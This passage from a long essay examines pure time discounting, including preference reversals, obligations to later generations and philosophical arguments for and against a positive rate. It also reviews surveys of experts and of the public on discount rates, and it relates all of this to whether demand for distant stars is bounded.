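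Discounting from a moving present creates a different problem, because preferences can reverse as time passes. Ruth, the hyperbolic discounter with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t), controls a store of fuel that can power one city for a year in year 100 or two such cities for a year in year 120. Today, the single city is worth 1/11, or 0.09, and the pair 2/13, or 0.15, so she plans to wait. In year 100, the single city is worth 1 and the pair only 2/3, so she burns the fuel. Her preference switched in year 90, though she had learned nothing new and her discount function had not changed. A trader could charge her a fee today to swap the earlier option for the later one, and another fee in year 100 to swap back.

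Tom, who discounts at a constant 0.1 per cent, values the later option at 1.96 times the earlier one in every year, so he always prefers it. Somebody who discounts at 4 per cent values it at 0.90 times the earlier one in every year, and so always prefers the single city.

Strotz proved that when the present moves, only a constant discount rate guarantees that a person will stick to an earlier plan. Suppose someone is dividing a fixed stock between two future years, 10 and 11. The best division depends on the ratio of the two weights, D(11)/D(10). When year 10 arrives, the two years are zero and one year away, so the ratio becomes D(1)/D(0). The person will stick to the plan only if the two ratios are equal. For this to hold for every pair of years and every date on which the person might reconsider, D must fall by the same proportion each year, which is exponential discounting. Ramsey had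 reached the same conclusion about successive generations 27 years earlier.

The theorem does not apply when the evaluation date is fixed. If Ruth always counted from year 0, then in year 100 she would still compare 1/11 with 2/13 and would wait as planned. Goetz defended exponential discounting by writing that every alternative is provably inconsistent. A commenter replied that the proof covers only people who keep measuring delay from the present, and that someone could instead use a schedule tied to fixed dates. Oddly, hyperbolic discounters using such a schedule would become more patient as the centuries passed. In year 1,000, Ruth would discount the coming year at about 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at the start.

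Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish the two properties by name. Preferences are time consistent if a plan that is best today remains best when people reconsider it later. They are time invariant if people rank the options ahead of them the same way whatever the date. Ruth's preferences have one property or the other, depending on how she counts time.

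| Discounting | Time consistent | Time invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from a fixed date or a moving present | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, from a moving present | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, from a fixed date | Yes | No |

Exponential discounting has both properties whether people measure time from a fixed date or from the present, so we can't tell from an exponential discounter's choices whether their evaluation date moves.

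Ruth's demand for distant stars is unbounded at every date, but if she always discounts from the current date, she can't rely on herself to wait for them. Suppose she is due to receive a galaxy in a million years. Today she would give up only one part in 100,000 of it to have it ten years sooner. Ten years before delivery, she would give up half of it to have the rest at once. Strotz describes two remedies. She can bind her later self, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast, or she can choose the best of the plans she will actually follow.

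The same problem can occur between generations. A commenter on Goetz's post suggested that people care more about themselves than about later generations, but hardly distinguish between people 100 and 101 generations away. If they could, they would commit humanity to a policy that favours the current generation and takes the long view afterwards. Without such a commitment, each new generation would favour itself and postpone the long view again.

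### The claims of later generations

A constant rate avoids these reversals, but the most serious objection to bounded demand remains. Imagine a community that lives around the sun at a constant level of wellbeing. Its members have ordinary lifespans, and each generation discounts at 1 per cent a year from its own present. To the people alive in year 0, the whole future is worth 100 years of wellbeing at that level, and everything after year 500 is worth about eight months. They therefore agree to sell a patient buyer all rights to the solar system after year 500, in exchange for resources that would immediately add the equivalent of a full year of wellbeing.

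Five hundred years later, people with the same values live in a solar system that somebody else owns. To them, the years their ancestors sold are worth 100 years of wellbeing, about 150 times the value the sellers placed on them. Each generation can be nearly content with a few centuries, but each wants different ones, so together their claims cover all of time.

A defender of bounded demand can reply that exponential discounters never reject their original plan. Discounting from year 500 instead of year 0 multiplies every weight by 148, which can't change which plan is best, so the descendants should agree that their ancestors were right to sell.

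Strotz's theorem does not show this, because he takes past consumption as given and asks how people will divide the stock that remains. The people of year 500 agree with their ancestors about how to divide whatever is left, but the sale has left them nothing. Whether they should approve of the sale depends on how much weight they give to their ancestors' gain, which their attitude to the future does not determine.

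| How people in year 500 weigh year 0 | Value of the ancestors' gain | Value of what the ancestors sold |
|---|---|---|
| They extend the same function into the past | 148 | 100 |
| They give past and present years equal weight | 1 | 100 |
| They discount the past for its distance from the present | 0.007 | 100 |
| They ignore the past | 0 | 100 |

The descendants approve of the sale only if they think a year of wellbeing five centuries ago matters 148 times as much as a year of their own. Few people who discount the future value the past this way. At the same rate, saving one life in Tutankhamun's time, more than 3,300 years ago, would have been worth over 200 trillion lives today. Another commenter on Goetz's post calculated that, with a half-life of 1,000 years, sending one person back to the start of the universe for one year would be worth a number of healthy life-years more than four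 million digits long.

Goetz thought it more reasonable to discount the past by its distance from the present, like the future. A commenter objected that judgements would then change with the date. Judged from year 0, a benefit in that year matters more than an equal benefit in year 100, but judged from year 200, the benefit in year 100 matters more. No plan can break down as a result, since nobody can change the past. But the descendants, and everyone else in their time who discounts at 1 per cent, would judge the sale a terrible mistake.

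The defender can instead fix the evaluation date at year 0, so that the descendants' loss always counts for eight months. This is coherent, but the people of year 500 could ask why discounting should start from their ancestors' date rather than their own. They have the same discount rate and the same arguments for it, so appealing to impatience doesn't settle the question.

#### One group or many

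Millner and Heal's work on groups explains why a fixed date can seem fair in one case and unfair in another. They show that a group whose members discount at different rates can plan consistently if each member's influence shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. Other economists had argued that consistent planning required one member to dictate. Suppose a council starts by giving equal weight to two people, who discount at 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent a year. To keep to its plan, it must give the more patient person about 99 per cent of the weight after 500 years. A council that kept the weights equal would be time invariant, meaning that it applied the same rule at every date, but it would overturn its own earlier plans.

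Millner and Heal test the choice on 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share on a wild life, and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would see that only the twins' ages and holdings have changed, and would take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to feel that Ada should live with her choices. The day of the inheritance is a natural date to count from, because both twins were there and received a share.

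If the sellers of the solar system were immortal, they would be like Ada in year 500. They would have enjoyed the buyer's payment and could hardly complain. But if the sellers are mortal, the people of year 500 never received the payment or agreed to the sale. Their situation is closer to Millner and Heal's other example, a country whose oil will last for many generations. There, each generation decides afresh how much to extract, based on its own opinions. Millner and Heal consider time invariance the more realistic description of that process, since past and future citizens have no vote, but they don't claim that it is right.

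For a moral assessment of the oil, they describe adding up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Each person's impatience affects how to spread benefits over that person's life, but it need not affect how much weight their generation receives. So even if everyone in a community were impatient about their own life, the community could still owe the people of year 500 as much as the people of year 0.

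Strotz thought that even one person over time was "an infinity of individuals", whose interests are no easier to compare than those of different people. He compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest decides each year how to divide the income, knowing that he will be the next to die and that the next brother may have other favourites. Strotz was willing to let people bind their future selves if the commitment started a couple of years later, because a person today is as good a judge as anybody of how to weigh one distant date against another. He worried about commitments that bring an immediate gain and a later loss, and his extreme case was a man who sells himself into bondage. A community that sells its descendants' solar system for a year's worth of extra wellbeing makes that kind of commitment, but its descendants suffer the loss.

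The sellers' demand is still bounded, since they get more than 99 per cent of what they want from the first 500 years. A bargain that only has to satisfy people now alive can rely on that. If later generations must also accept the bargain, the buyer has to give up more, and how much more depends on whether those generations' values are satiable. Satiable generations need about one planet each, so a buyer could leave them one star at a time, out of at least 10²¹, for as long as stars burn. Each generation with linear values would want every star it could reach in its own next thousand years. Over millions of years those claims would grow to include whole galaxies, leaving little for a patient buyer.

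## Reasons offered for discounting, and how far into the future they reach

The sellers of the solar system need a reason to treat their descendants' years as nearly worthless. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, mostly with the next few centuries in mind. Bounded demand requires a reason that applies for much longer, because the weight on future years has to keep shrinking for as long as settlers keep reaching new stars. Someone who discounted at 1 per cent a year for a thousand years and then stopped would still value half the stars in the affectable universe, 30 billion years from now, as much as about 2 × 10¹⁷ stars today.

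### The case against any pure rate

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it clear that when a person lives can't affect how much their happiness matters from an impartial point of view. Many critics of utilitarianism agree. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, cites John Rawls, who found no grounds for discounting future wellbeing merely because of time. He also quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who argues that people's claims depend on things like how needy or deserving they are. Being born later doesn't make anyone less needy or deserving, so on Caney's view it can't weaken their claims.

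Derek Parfit reviewed six arguments for discounting in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and rejected them all. His usual reply was that the argument justifies discounting for something that tends to go with time, not for time itself. For example, if later people will probably be richer, we can give less weight to benefits for the rich, but not to benefits for the poor among them. Parfit also imagined that, for the same price, we could prevent either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a greater one in 200. Someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year would prevent the minor one unless the greater one was at least 2.7 times as bad, even though only the date favours that choice.

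In 1992, Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer "because one evening Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert", a passage Cowen quotes in his later article. Cleopatra died in 30 BC. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit in her time counts about 800 million times as much as the same benefit now. Losing sixty years of life today is then only as bad as losing two seconds of life in her time, so the dessert would justify the death. At 0.1 per cent, it would not, because the sixty years count as much as nearly eight years of life in her time.

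Defenders of discounting can answer many such examples by choosing a lower rate. Cowen calculates that at 5 per cent a year, one benefit today equals more than 39 billion of the same benefits in 500 years. At 1 per cent, it equals only 145. The extreme results still occur at the lower rate, but further in the future.

| Rate | Years until one life today outweighs a million lives | Years until it outweighs eight billion lives |
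|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 22,800 |
| 1% | 1,380 | 2,280 |
| 5% | 276 | 456 |

Demand can be bounded only if the weight of later lives falls towards zero. There must then be some date after which one life today outweighs a future population as large as today's. Anyone who finds that incredible no matter how distant the date must reject bounded demand, whatever they think of discounting over a century.

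### Impatience within a life

Impatience about one's own life needs less defence than discounting across generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) considers preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they prefer. On this view, a fan's preference for the New York Knicks, a basketball team, counts even if the fan can't justify it to an outsider. So does the fan's preference that the team win in 2022 instead of 2030. This defence doesn't extend to different generations, because no single person has a preference between living now and living later.

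For somebody with an ordinary lifespan, the defence therefore covers less than a century. It could cover a million years for somebody who expected to live that long, but they might still ask why their later years should matter less to them. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, thinks the best answer is roughly that there will be less of that person around to enjoy those years. The standard version of this answer relies on psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions between a person's present and future selves, and on continuity, an unbroken chain of such links. Ahmed argues that this version can justify only a form of discounting that others could exploit.

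Basing concern for one's future on both connectedness and continuity also leads to unbounded demand. Connectedness fades over time, but continuity keeps its full strength as long as the chain of connections is unbroken. If a tenth of someone's concern for their future depends on continuity, a year of their life a million years from now keeps at least a tenth of its weight.

### Kinship between generations

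Mogensen defends discounting between generations by appealing to ordinary partiality. The next generation consists of our children, or our nieces and nephews if we have no children. Common-sense morality allows, and perhaps requires, parents to favour their children strongly. It allows a weaker preference for grandchildren, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. Mogensen concludes that we may give each generation less weight than the one before.

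Justifying discounting by our closer ties to some people avoids Caney's argument, which considers only reasons that apply to everybody. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, people alive now could favour their grandchildren over people born in 2500 without denying that both matter equally from an impartial point of view.

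One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to defend the usual discount rate was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so kinship could not excuse, for example, poisoning a distant generation. Mogensen finds Parfit's claim about relationships hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one stranger, but would think it wrong to do so if that person were their own child.

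Parfit's second objection matters more for bounded demand. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test discount rates. At a rate of 1.5 per cent a year, one person alive now counts as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now. Someone who justifies this by kinship must also value a member of their own family above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls that excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight given to future people should never fall below about 1/500.

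The discount function therefore has two parts, a constant concern for everybody and an extra concern for relatives that fades over time. If the extra concern halves with each 30-year generation, it shrinks by about 2.3 per cent a year, and after nine generations, or 270 years, it is no larger than the 1/500 owed to strangers. The total weight then levels off at about 1/500. At that weight, half the stars in the affectable universe, 30 billion years from now, would count for as much as about 10¹⁹ stars today. Mogensen recognises that large populations in the far future could dominate decisions, and that people now might owe them very large sacrifices.

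Kinship also seems to give no reason to discount other people's descendants. Most citizens of rich countries are no more closely related to the present inhabitants of poor countries than to the future ones, so the discount rate between the two groups should be zero. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a matter for humanity as a whole. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two of them by working together. Together they have most reason to save their own children, though neither has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Similarly, everyone now alive may together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones.

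On this collective view, no living person is a stranger with whom we could compare our descendants, so Mogensen imagines that we discovered human beings on another planet. Whether such people exist is a matter of luck, so their absence can't make it acceptable to discount our descendants more steeply. The collective view extends the discount to everyone's descendants, but the minimum weight still applies.

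### Shared moral burdens

Mogensen uses time as a stand-in for family distance. Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time matters in itself. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill the 5,000 people of Town One in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 people who will live in Town Two seventy years from now. She can stop only one, and many people Lloyd has asked think she should save Town One.

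That choice implies discounting at a rate of at least 0.26 per cent a year over the seventy years. Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination, but Lloyd doubts that this explains the judgement about the bunker. The victims are strangers in both cases, and Lloyd stipulates that society will hardly change, so the people of Town Two should be as easy to picture as those of Town One.

To explain why time might matter, Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as everything that the laws of physics allow them to influence from where they are now. This excludes the past and anything that a signal at the speed of light could not reach. He argues that people whose regions overlap share a moral burden, because many of the same events could call on them to act. Shared burdens, like friendship, can create special obligations. The woman's region overlaps more with those of the people of Town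 One than with those of the people of Town Two, so she owes Town One more.

Gregory Kavka and other critics objected that if distance in time weakens duties, distance in space should too. Lloyd replies with a geometric argument that if two people need rescuing at the same moment and the rescuer can reach both, each person's region overlaps the rescuer's to the same extent, however far away that person is.

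Beard and Kaczmarek object that Lloyd's overlap consists of duties people could have, whether or not they have them. People alive today could have owned slaves and would then have owed reparations, a duty they could not have shared with later generations. It seems absurd that this possibility strengthens their obligations to one another. But if Lloyd counted only actual duties, a man might have to save his ex-wife from a fire before his daughter, because he and his ex-wife have the same duties to their children. Lloyd told them that cases like this were one reason he chose possible duties.

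Another difficulty is the size of the overlap, which Lloyd leaves open because space and time may have no end. Suppose we count only the next ten billion years and ignore the expansion of space. The volume of spacetime that a person can influence is then proportional to the fourth power of the time remaining. Waiting seventy years reduces this volume by about three parts in a hundred million, but preferring Town One requires the weight to fall by at least a sixth. On this measure, a duty proportional to the overlap would take about 1.6 billion years to halve. Lloyd could make the duty depend much more steeply on the overlap, but he would need a reason for doing so.

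Lloyd argues that the weight levels off above zero, because no delay is long enough for one life today to outweigh a billion later lives, and because we have a general duty to save people, apart from any special obligations. He thinks it plausible that the minimum is somewhat below 1/500. His argument also implies no discount at all for beings without moral duties, such as most animals, because they have no region of moral concern that could overlap with ours.

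A weight that levels off makes preferences reverse as time passes, and both Lloyd and Mogensen accept this. Mogensen points out that a society consists of different people at different times, so nobody should expect it to be as consistent as one person. Lloyd gives an example in which a man's obligations change although his morals don't. The man, who is married to an archaeologist, sets up a charity, then learns from an oracle that she will die and he will marry a cancer researcher. He now has a reason to bind the charity to a museum of his first wife's discoveries, but he will later have a reason to regret doing so.

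### Who else can help

Beard and Kaczmarek start from the idea that everyone should receive equal care. People alive now can help both their contemporaries and later people, but later people can't help anyone alive now. If everybody cared equally about everyone they could help, later people would receive more care in total. To balance this, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people should care more about their contemporaries than about later people.

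Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with two collapsed mineshafts, joined by a tunnel that miners can crawl through from A to B but not back. You are in A and can help one trapped miner in either shaft. Miners in both shafts can help those in B, but only miners in A can help those in A, so they think you should favour A. They think the difference grows with the number of helpers. If two miners could each save a third miner and one refuses, the whole burden falls on the other. If 200 miners could each save one of 100 others, one refusal leaves 199 people to save the 100.

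Another argument uses the example of a miner who passes trapped colleagues while climbing out of a shaft. She can help them more easily than people on the surface can, but it would be unfair to leave the whole rescue to her. By the same reasoning, people alive now can often help later people cheaply because investments have time to grow, but they aren't obliged to do more than their share just because it is efficient.

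Beard and Kaczmarek give no discount function. The simplest would make a person's weight inversely proportional to the number of people who could help them. With a constant population and 80-year lives, that gives D(t) = 1/(1 + t/80), a simple hyperbolic function. The discount rate starts at 1.25 per cent a year, but a benefit a million years away keeps about 1/12,500 of its weight, and demand is unbounded.

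The weight would fall faster if the population grew as people settled new stars. The number of people alive at any date would then grow with the cube of time, and the number who had lived by then with its fourth power, so the weight would fall in proportion to 1/t⁴. This is the border of the convergence test, where the total still has no limit but a slightly steeper fall would give it one. But the number of people who need help grows too. If the weight depends on the number of helpers available per person in need, it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

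The argument also weakens when later people won't or can't help one another. Beard and Kaczmarek mention in a note that someone might consult a crystal ball and learn that future people won't help one another. They call this an important challenge and leave it for later work. Resources in space pose a harder version of the challenge. Nobody in a million years can restore a star that people burned today, so only people alive before it burns can save it for later people. On Beard and Kaczmarek's reasoning, those later people are more like the miners in shaft A.

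They suggest one test that does work like a constant discount rate. If a benefit to later people exceeds its cost by more than the long-term interest rate, it is fair to ask people now to pay. At 3 per cent, a benefit a million years away would have to exceed its cost by a factor with about 13,000 digits. They use the interest rate because it reflects how much people value having resources sooner. But by the Ramsey rule, the interest rate equals δ once growth stops, so the test would then justify impatience by appealing to savers' impatience.

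### Limits on sacrifice

Economists often defend discounting as a protection for the present generation. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation can make and that gives every later generation a small benefit forever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so almost any sacrifice by the first generation seems worthwhile. In one calculation, Arrow found that a nation should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called an "incredible and unacceptable strain".

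The philosopher Joseph Heath uses a similar argument to defend a positive rate in climate policy. But people can limit their sacrifices without giving later people less weight. A donor in London who gives 5 per cent of their income and refuses to give more has no reason to prefer curing one patient in Paris to curing two in Lima. If preventing either of Parfit's catastrophes requires the same sacrifice, a worry about sacrifice is no reason to prefer preventing the earlier one. Ord suspects that the solution is to limit what morality can demand. Giving up a large benefit now so that each later generation gains a little might be the better choice, but morality wouldn't always require it. Later people would then keep equal weight, and a person who could secure distant galaxies for them without any sacrifice would have every reason to do so.

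Heath also worries that if resources always grow when people invest them, a patient society could keep investing and never enjoy the results. Beard and Kaczmarek compare someone who does this to a miser who becomes very rich while living in poverty. Discounting prevents this only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of the postponed benefits. But such growth can't last forever in a finite region, so even a patient society eventually reaches a date after which waiting gains nothing.

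Heath's most practical argument is about how institutions divide responsibility. Few people think that geographical distance matters morally, but most accept that states should look after their own territory first, because they know it better and can help there more cheaply. Each generation could likewise take charge of itself and the next one or two. One objection is that policy analysts already count the cost and uncertainty of helping distant people, so a discount rate would count those factors twice. Another is that even if a state may give foreigners less aid, it may not poison their rivers. Even if the argument works, it supports a discount that soon levels off. The French health ministry puts France first, but the fact that Chile is further away than Morocco gives it no reason to count Chileans for less than Moroccans.

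### Endless streams of wellbeing

Another defence of discounting is mathematical. If one future yields one unit of wellbeing a year for ever and another yields two, the second is clearly better, but both sums are infinite. Discounting at any constant positive rate makes the sums finite, as long as there is a limit to how good a year can be. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few natural-looking conditions on how to rank endless futures imply some impatience. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking can treat all generations equally, count every improvement, and be continuous, meaning roughly that very small changes in every year never cause a jump in the ranking.

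Ramsey avoided infinite totals without discounting the future. He assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called bliss, and asked how a nation could minimise its total shortfall from bliss over all time. That total can be finite even if the future never ends. The nation should save an amount that, multiplied by the benefit of an extra pound of spending, equals its current distance from bliss.

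Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* keeps the sums but uses a set of numbers that includes infinite ones. A future that yields one unit a year has running totals of 1, 2, 3, ..., and Ord treats this list as a single infinite number, ω. A future that yields two units a year has running totals of 2, 4, 6, ..., which make 2ω, exactly twice as much. A future that yields nothing in its first year and one unit a year after that is worth ω − 1. These numbers, known as hyperreals, obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

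With these values, improving any year makes a future better, and swapping a finite number of years makes no difference. The ranking avoids Diamond's result by giving up continuity. Suppose that losing one unit today brings a fixed gain every year forever. However small the gain, its total is infinite and outweighs the loss, but the ranking reverses when the gain is exactly zero.

The method can also compare endless expansions. If the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time and each yields one unit a year, the total is ω²(ω + 1)²/4. Leaving a year later reduces it by ω³, an infinitely small share of that total. Someone who ranks futures this way is therefore as patient about delay as someone who adds up a very long finite future without discounting.

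Ord lists several limitations. The value of some streams, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on, depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers. Mathematicians have proved that any ranking which treats generations equally and counts every improvement must either leave some pairs of futures unranked or rely on the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can write it down explicitly. Without the arbitrary choice in its construction, Ord's method ranks futures the same way as an older rule, the overtaking criterion, which prefers the future whose running total eventually stays ahead. Ord's numbers also measure how much better one future is than another.

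These limitations are a reason to keep working on the mathematics of infinity, but they hardly justify valuing a life in the year 3000 at 1/17,000 of a life today, as a rate of 1 per cent does. Ord calls it rash to change how we value finite futures because infinite ones are hard to rank. The convenience argument also doesn't support any particular rate. A rate of 10⁻¹⁶ a year also makes the sums finite, and it puts the 99 per cent horizon about 10¹⁷ years away, long after the last ordinary stars have burned out.

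### Whether impatience survives reflection

Someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year because of kinship or shared burdens should instead give remote people a small but lasting weight. If they discount because later people have more helpers, the weight should fall roughly as a power of time. A wish to limit sacrifice isn't a reason to discount at all. In each case, demand is still unbounded if the person's values are linear.

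Consistency is the only consideration that favours a constant rate, because discounting at a varying rate from a moving present leads people to abandon their plans. But it isn't a reason to discount, since a rate of zero is also constant. Zero is the only constant rate at which the weight given to remote people stays above some minimum, so anyone who insists on both a consistent plan and lasting concern for every future person must not discount at all.

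It is also unclear whether reason favours a constant discount rate. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene agrees with the philosopher Craig Callender that if discounting is rational at all, discounting at a changing rate is rational too. Greene adds that time neutralists, who regard all discounting as irrational, take a discount rate of zero as the standard.

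An impatient person can keep a constant discount rate by treating it as a basic preference that needs no justification, as a fan might treat loyalty to a team. These arguments do not prove that person inconsistent, but the person has to accept that one life now outweighs eight billion lives 2,300 years from now. Lloyd notes that a few writers, possibly including Heath, might accept conclusions of this kind.

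Most people probably would not accept that one life today can outweigh any number of later lives, provided those lives are distant enough. Even a very small concession on this point makes a great difference. Suppose someone who discounts the future decides that one life today should never outweigh more than eight billion later ones, however distant. Their decisions about the next two thousand years would stay almost exactly the same. But half the stars in the affectable universe, 30 billion years from now, would be worth as much to them as about 600 billion stars today.

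## How impatient people and experts are found to be

People could apply a constant discount rate even if philosophers struggle to justify one. Economists have estimated rates by questioning experts, polling the public and studying house prices. Their estimates range from zero to more than 15 per cent a year. At a constant rate δ, the 99 per cent horizon is about 10/δ years away, so it could be as near as 60 years or, at a rate of zero, never arrive.

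### What experts recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of economists who had published on social discounting, the discounting of the costs and benefits of public projects. In 2014 the researchers emailed the 627 such economists they had identified and asked for a single worldwide value of δ, covering more than 100 years, for judging projects that affect later generations. Of these economists, 180 gave one.

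In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers the same questions in 2016 and 2017. They found 46 with relevant publications. Of these, 29 replied, but only 14 were willing to give a figure for δ.

| | Rate of pure time preference | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, most common answer | 0 | None |
| Economists, median | 0.5% | 2,000 years |
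| Economists, mean | 1.1% | 900 years |
| Economists, highest answer | 8% | 130 years |
| Philosophers, most common answer and median | 0 | None |
| Philosophers, mean | 0.9% | 1,100 years |

About 64 per cent of the philosophers and 25 per cent of the economists put the rate of pure time preference at zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a broad consensus among experts for a rate at or near zero, but only 38 per cent of the economists put it at 0.1 per cent or less.

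The two groups agree much more closely about the discount rate for money. Nearly 80 per cent of the economists, and all but one of the philosophers who answered, would accept 2 per cent a year. But people with different views about time can reach that figure. If consumption grows by 1.6 per cent a year, the Ramsey rule gives 2 per cent for somebody with a δ of zero and an η of 1.25, and also for somebody with a δ of 0.4 per cent and an η of 1. Both would give the same advice about a sea wall, but only the second has a horizon, which is about 2,500 years away.

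The figures for δ also depend on whose answers are counted. Among the ten philosophers who gave values for both δ and η, the median δ is 0.075 per cent. Leaving out the four who gave only δ thus changes the median philosopher's horizon from no finite limit to about 13,000 years. The median δ was 0.38 per cent among economists who answered the first email and 0.9 per cent among those who needed reminders. When Drupp and colleagues followed up with a random sample of people who had not replied, the 12 who then gave a δ had a median of 1 per cent. They found no significant bias in the overall discount rates that economists recommended, but the typical economist's horizon may be nearer 1,000 years than 2,000.

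Some of the positive answers reflect the risk of catastrophe rather than pure time preference. One economist wrote that δ should reflect "some catastrophic risk: 0.2% or so", and a philosopher thought it reasonable to include the risk of extinction in the rate. Other respondents favoured rates that decline. One philosopher appealed to the Confucian idea of differentiated love, which they thought justifies a positive rate that falls to zero over a few generations. Respondents could record such a view only in the comments. Someone who discounts at 2 per cent for 50 years and not at all afterwards has an average rate of 1 per cent over a century, the same as someone who discounts at 1 per cent for ever. The constant discounter's horizon is 1,000 years, but the other person gives every date after the first 50 years a weight of 0.37 and has no horizon.

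### Whether experts should settle the rate

Governments already consult specialists about discounting. Drupp and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that specialists have spent far more time on the question than other people. Several specialists were less confident. One economist told them that economists have very little special expertise in knowing the right number. A philosopher in the later survey thought that nobody was qualified to make such value judgements for the public, and that the rate should come from political deliberation.

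Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, distinguishes descriptivists, who take δ from the preferences that people state or reveal, from prescriptivists, who also draw on social preferences and moral theory. He argues that even prescriptivists should not expect much help from moral philosophers, because choosing δ requires a substantive moral judgement that knowing moral theory does not equip anyone to make. His argument is persuasive about the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent, since no argument for discounting is that precise. It is less persuasive about the choice between zero and any positive number, on which bounded demand mostly depends, because the arguments of Parfit and his critics apply directly there.

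There is also no neutral way to combine the answers. The economists' mean rate gives a horizon of about 900 years. Weitzman, working with an earlier survey, instead averaged the discount factors. With a quarter of economists at a rate of zero, the average factor never falls below 0.25, so this method gives no finite horizon for the profession as a whole. Drupp and colleagues note that the right weighting depends on whether the experts disagree about values or are making uncertain forecasts. The disagreement about δ is mostly about values.

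Expert opinion matters even less for finding out what a particular impatient person wants, because that depends on the person's own rate of pure time preference, and most people are not economists or philosophers.

### Lives now against lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, polled about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same and said the government could afford only one. The first would save 100 lives now and the second 200 lives in 25 years. Interviewers then changed the number of later lives and asked again. Cropper and colleagues used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

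The table shows these medians and the constant yearly rate that would produce each. The last two columns show the predictions of two discount functions.

| Delay | Median answer | Average yearly rate | Hyperbolic function | One-off penalty, then 2.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 lives | 16.8% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 3.1 | 11.2% | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 25 years | 6.4 | 7.4% | 13 | 6.4 |
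| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 23 | 12 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% | 40 | 45 |

At a constant discount rate of 16.8 per cent, the median respondent's horizon would be 60 years, and at 3.8 per cent it would be about 260. But the rate falls as the delay grows, so Cropper and colleagues rejected a constant rate and tried two alternatives. One was a rate that declines linearly with the delay. Fitted to the answers for 25 and 100 years, it reaches zero after 122 years and then turns negative, so each later generation would count for more than the one before. Cropper and colleagues treated it only as an approximation for the period they had asked about.

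The other function was hyperbolic, with a yearly discount rate of 0.8/t, or 0.8 per cent after a century. (The paper prints this as the fraction 0.08, ten times too high by its own formula.) The weight of a life then falls in proportion to 1/t^0.8, which is too slow to bound the median respondent's demand even if they never leave home. To them, using half the stars in the affectable universe for a year, 30 billion years from now, would be worth as much as using about 20 trillion stars for a year today.

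The last column shows that a very different function, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, fits at least as well. It multiplies the weight of every later life by 0.3 and then discounts at a constant 2.6 per cent a year, both chosen to match the answers for 25 and 100 years. Its horizon is about 390 years. The two functions give similar weights to a life a century away, but a million years away the weight is about 1/63,000 on the hyperbolic function and about 10⁻¹¹³⁰⁰ on the quasi-hyperbolic one. Even perfect data about the next hundred years could not rule out a change in the rate after that.

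Individuals also differed widely. Forty-seven per cent would rather save 100 lives today than 7,000 in a century, which implies an average rate above 4.2 per cent and, if that rate is constant, a horizon of less than 240 years. About 10 per cent had negative rates, because they would rather save fewer lives later than more lives now.

Many respondents had reasons other than impatience. When Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who always chose the present why they did so, 31 per cent said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future is uncertain. Neither reason involves giving later lives less weight. Another 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. The measured rates therefore probably overstate δ.

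#### How the question is put

In 2003 Shane Frederick, who studies how people make decisions, tested how much the wording of such questions matters by giving 401 people different versions. Lloyd reports that when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. This implies a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year and a horizon of about 850 years. The corresponding answer in the earlier polls was about 4,500 lives.

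In other versions of the question, the discount disappeared. Asked to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 per cent called them equally bad. Eighty per cent preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present generation and nobody later. But 54 per cent preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years. That choice gives up 55 later lives to save 45 more now, which implies a discount rate of at least 0.8 per cent a year.

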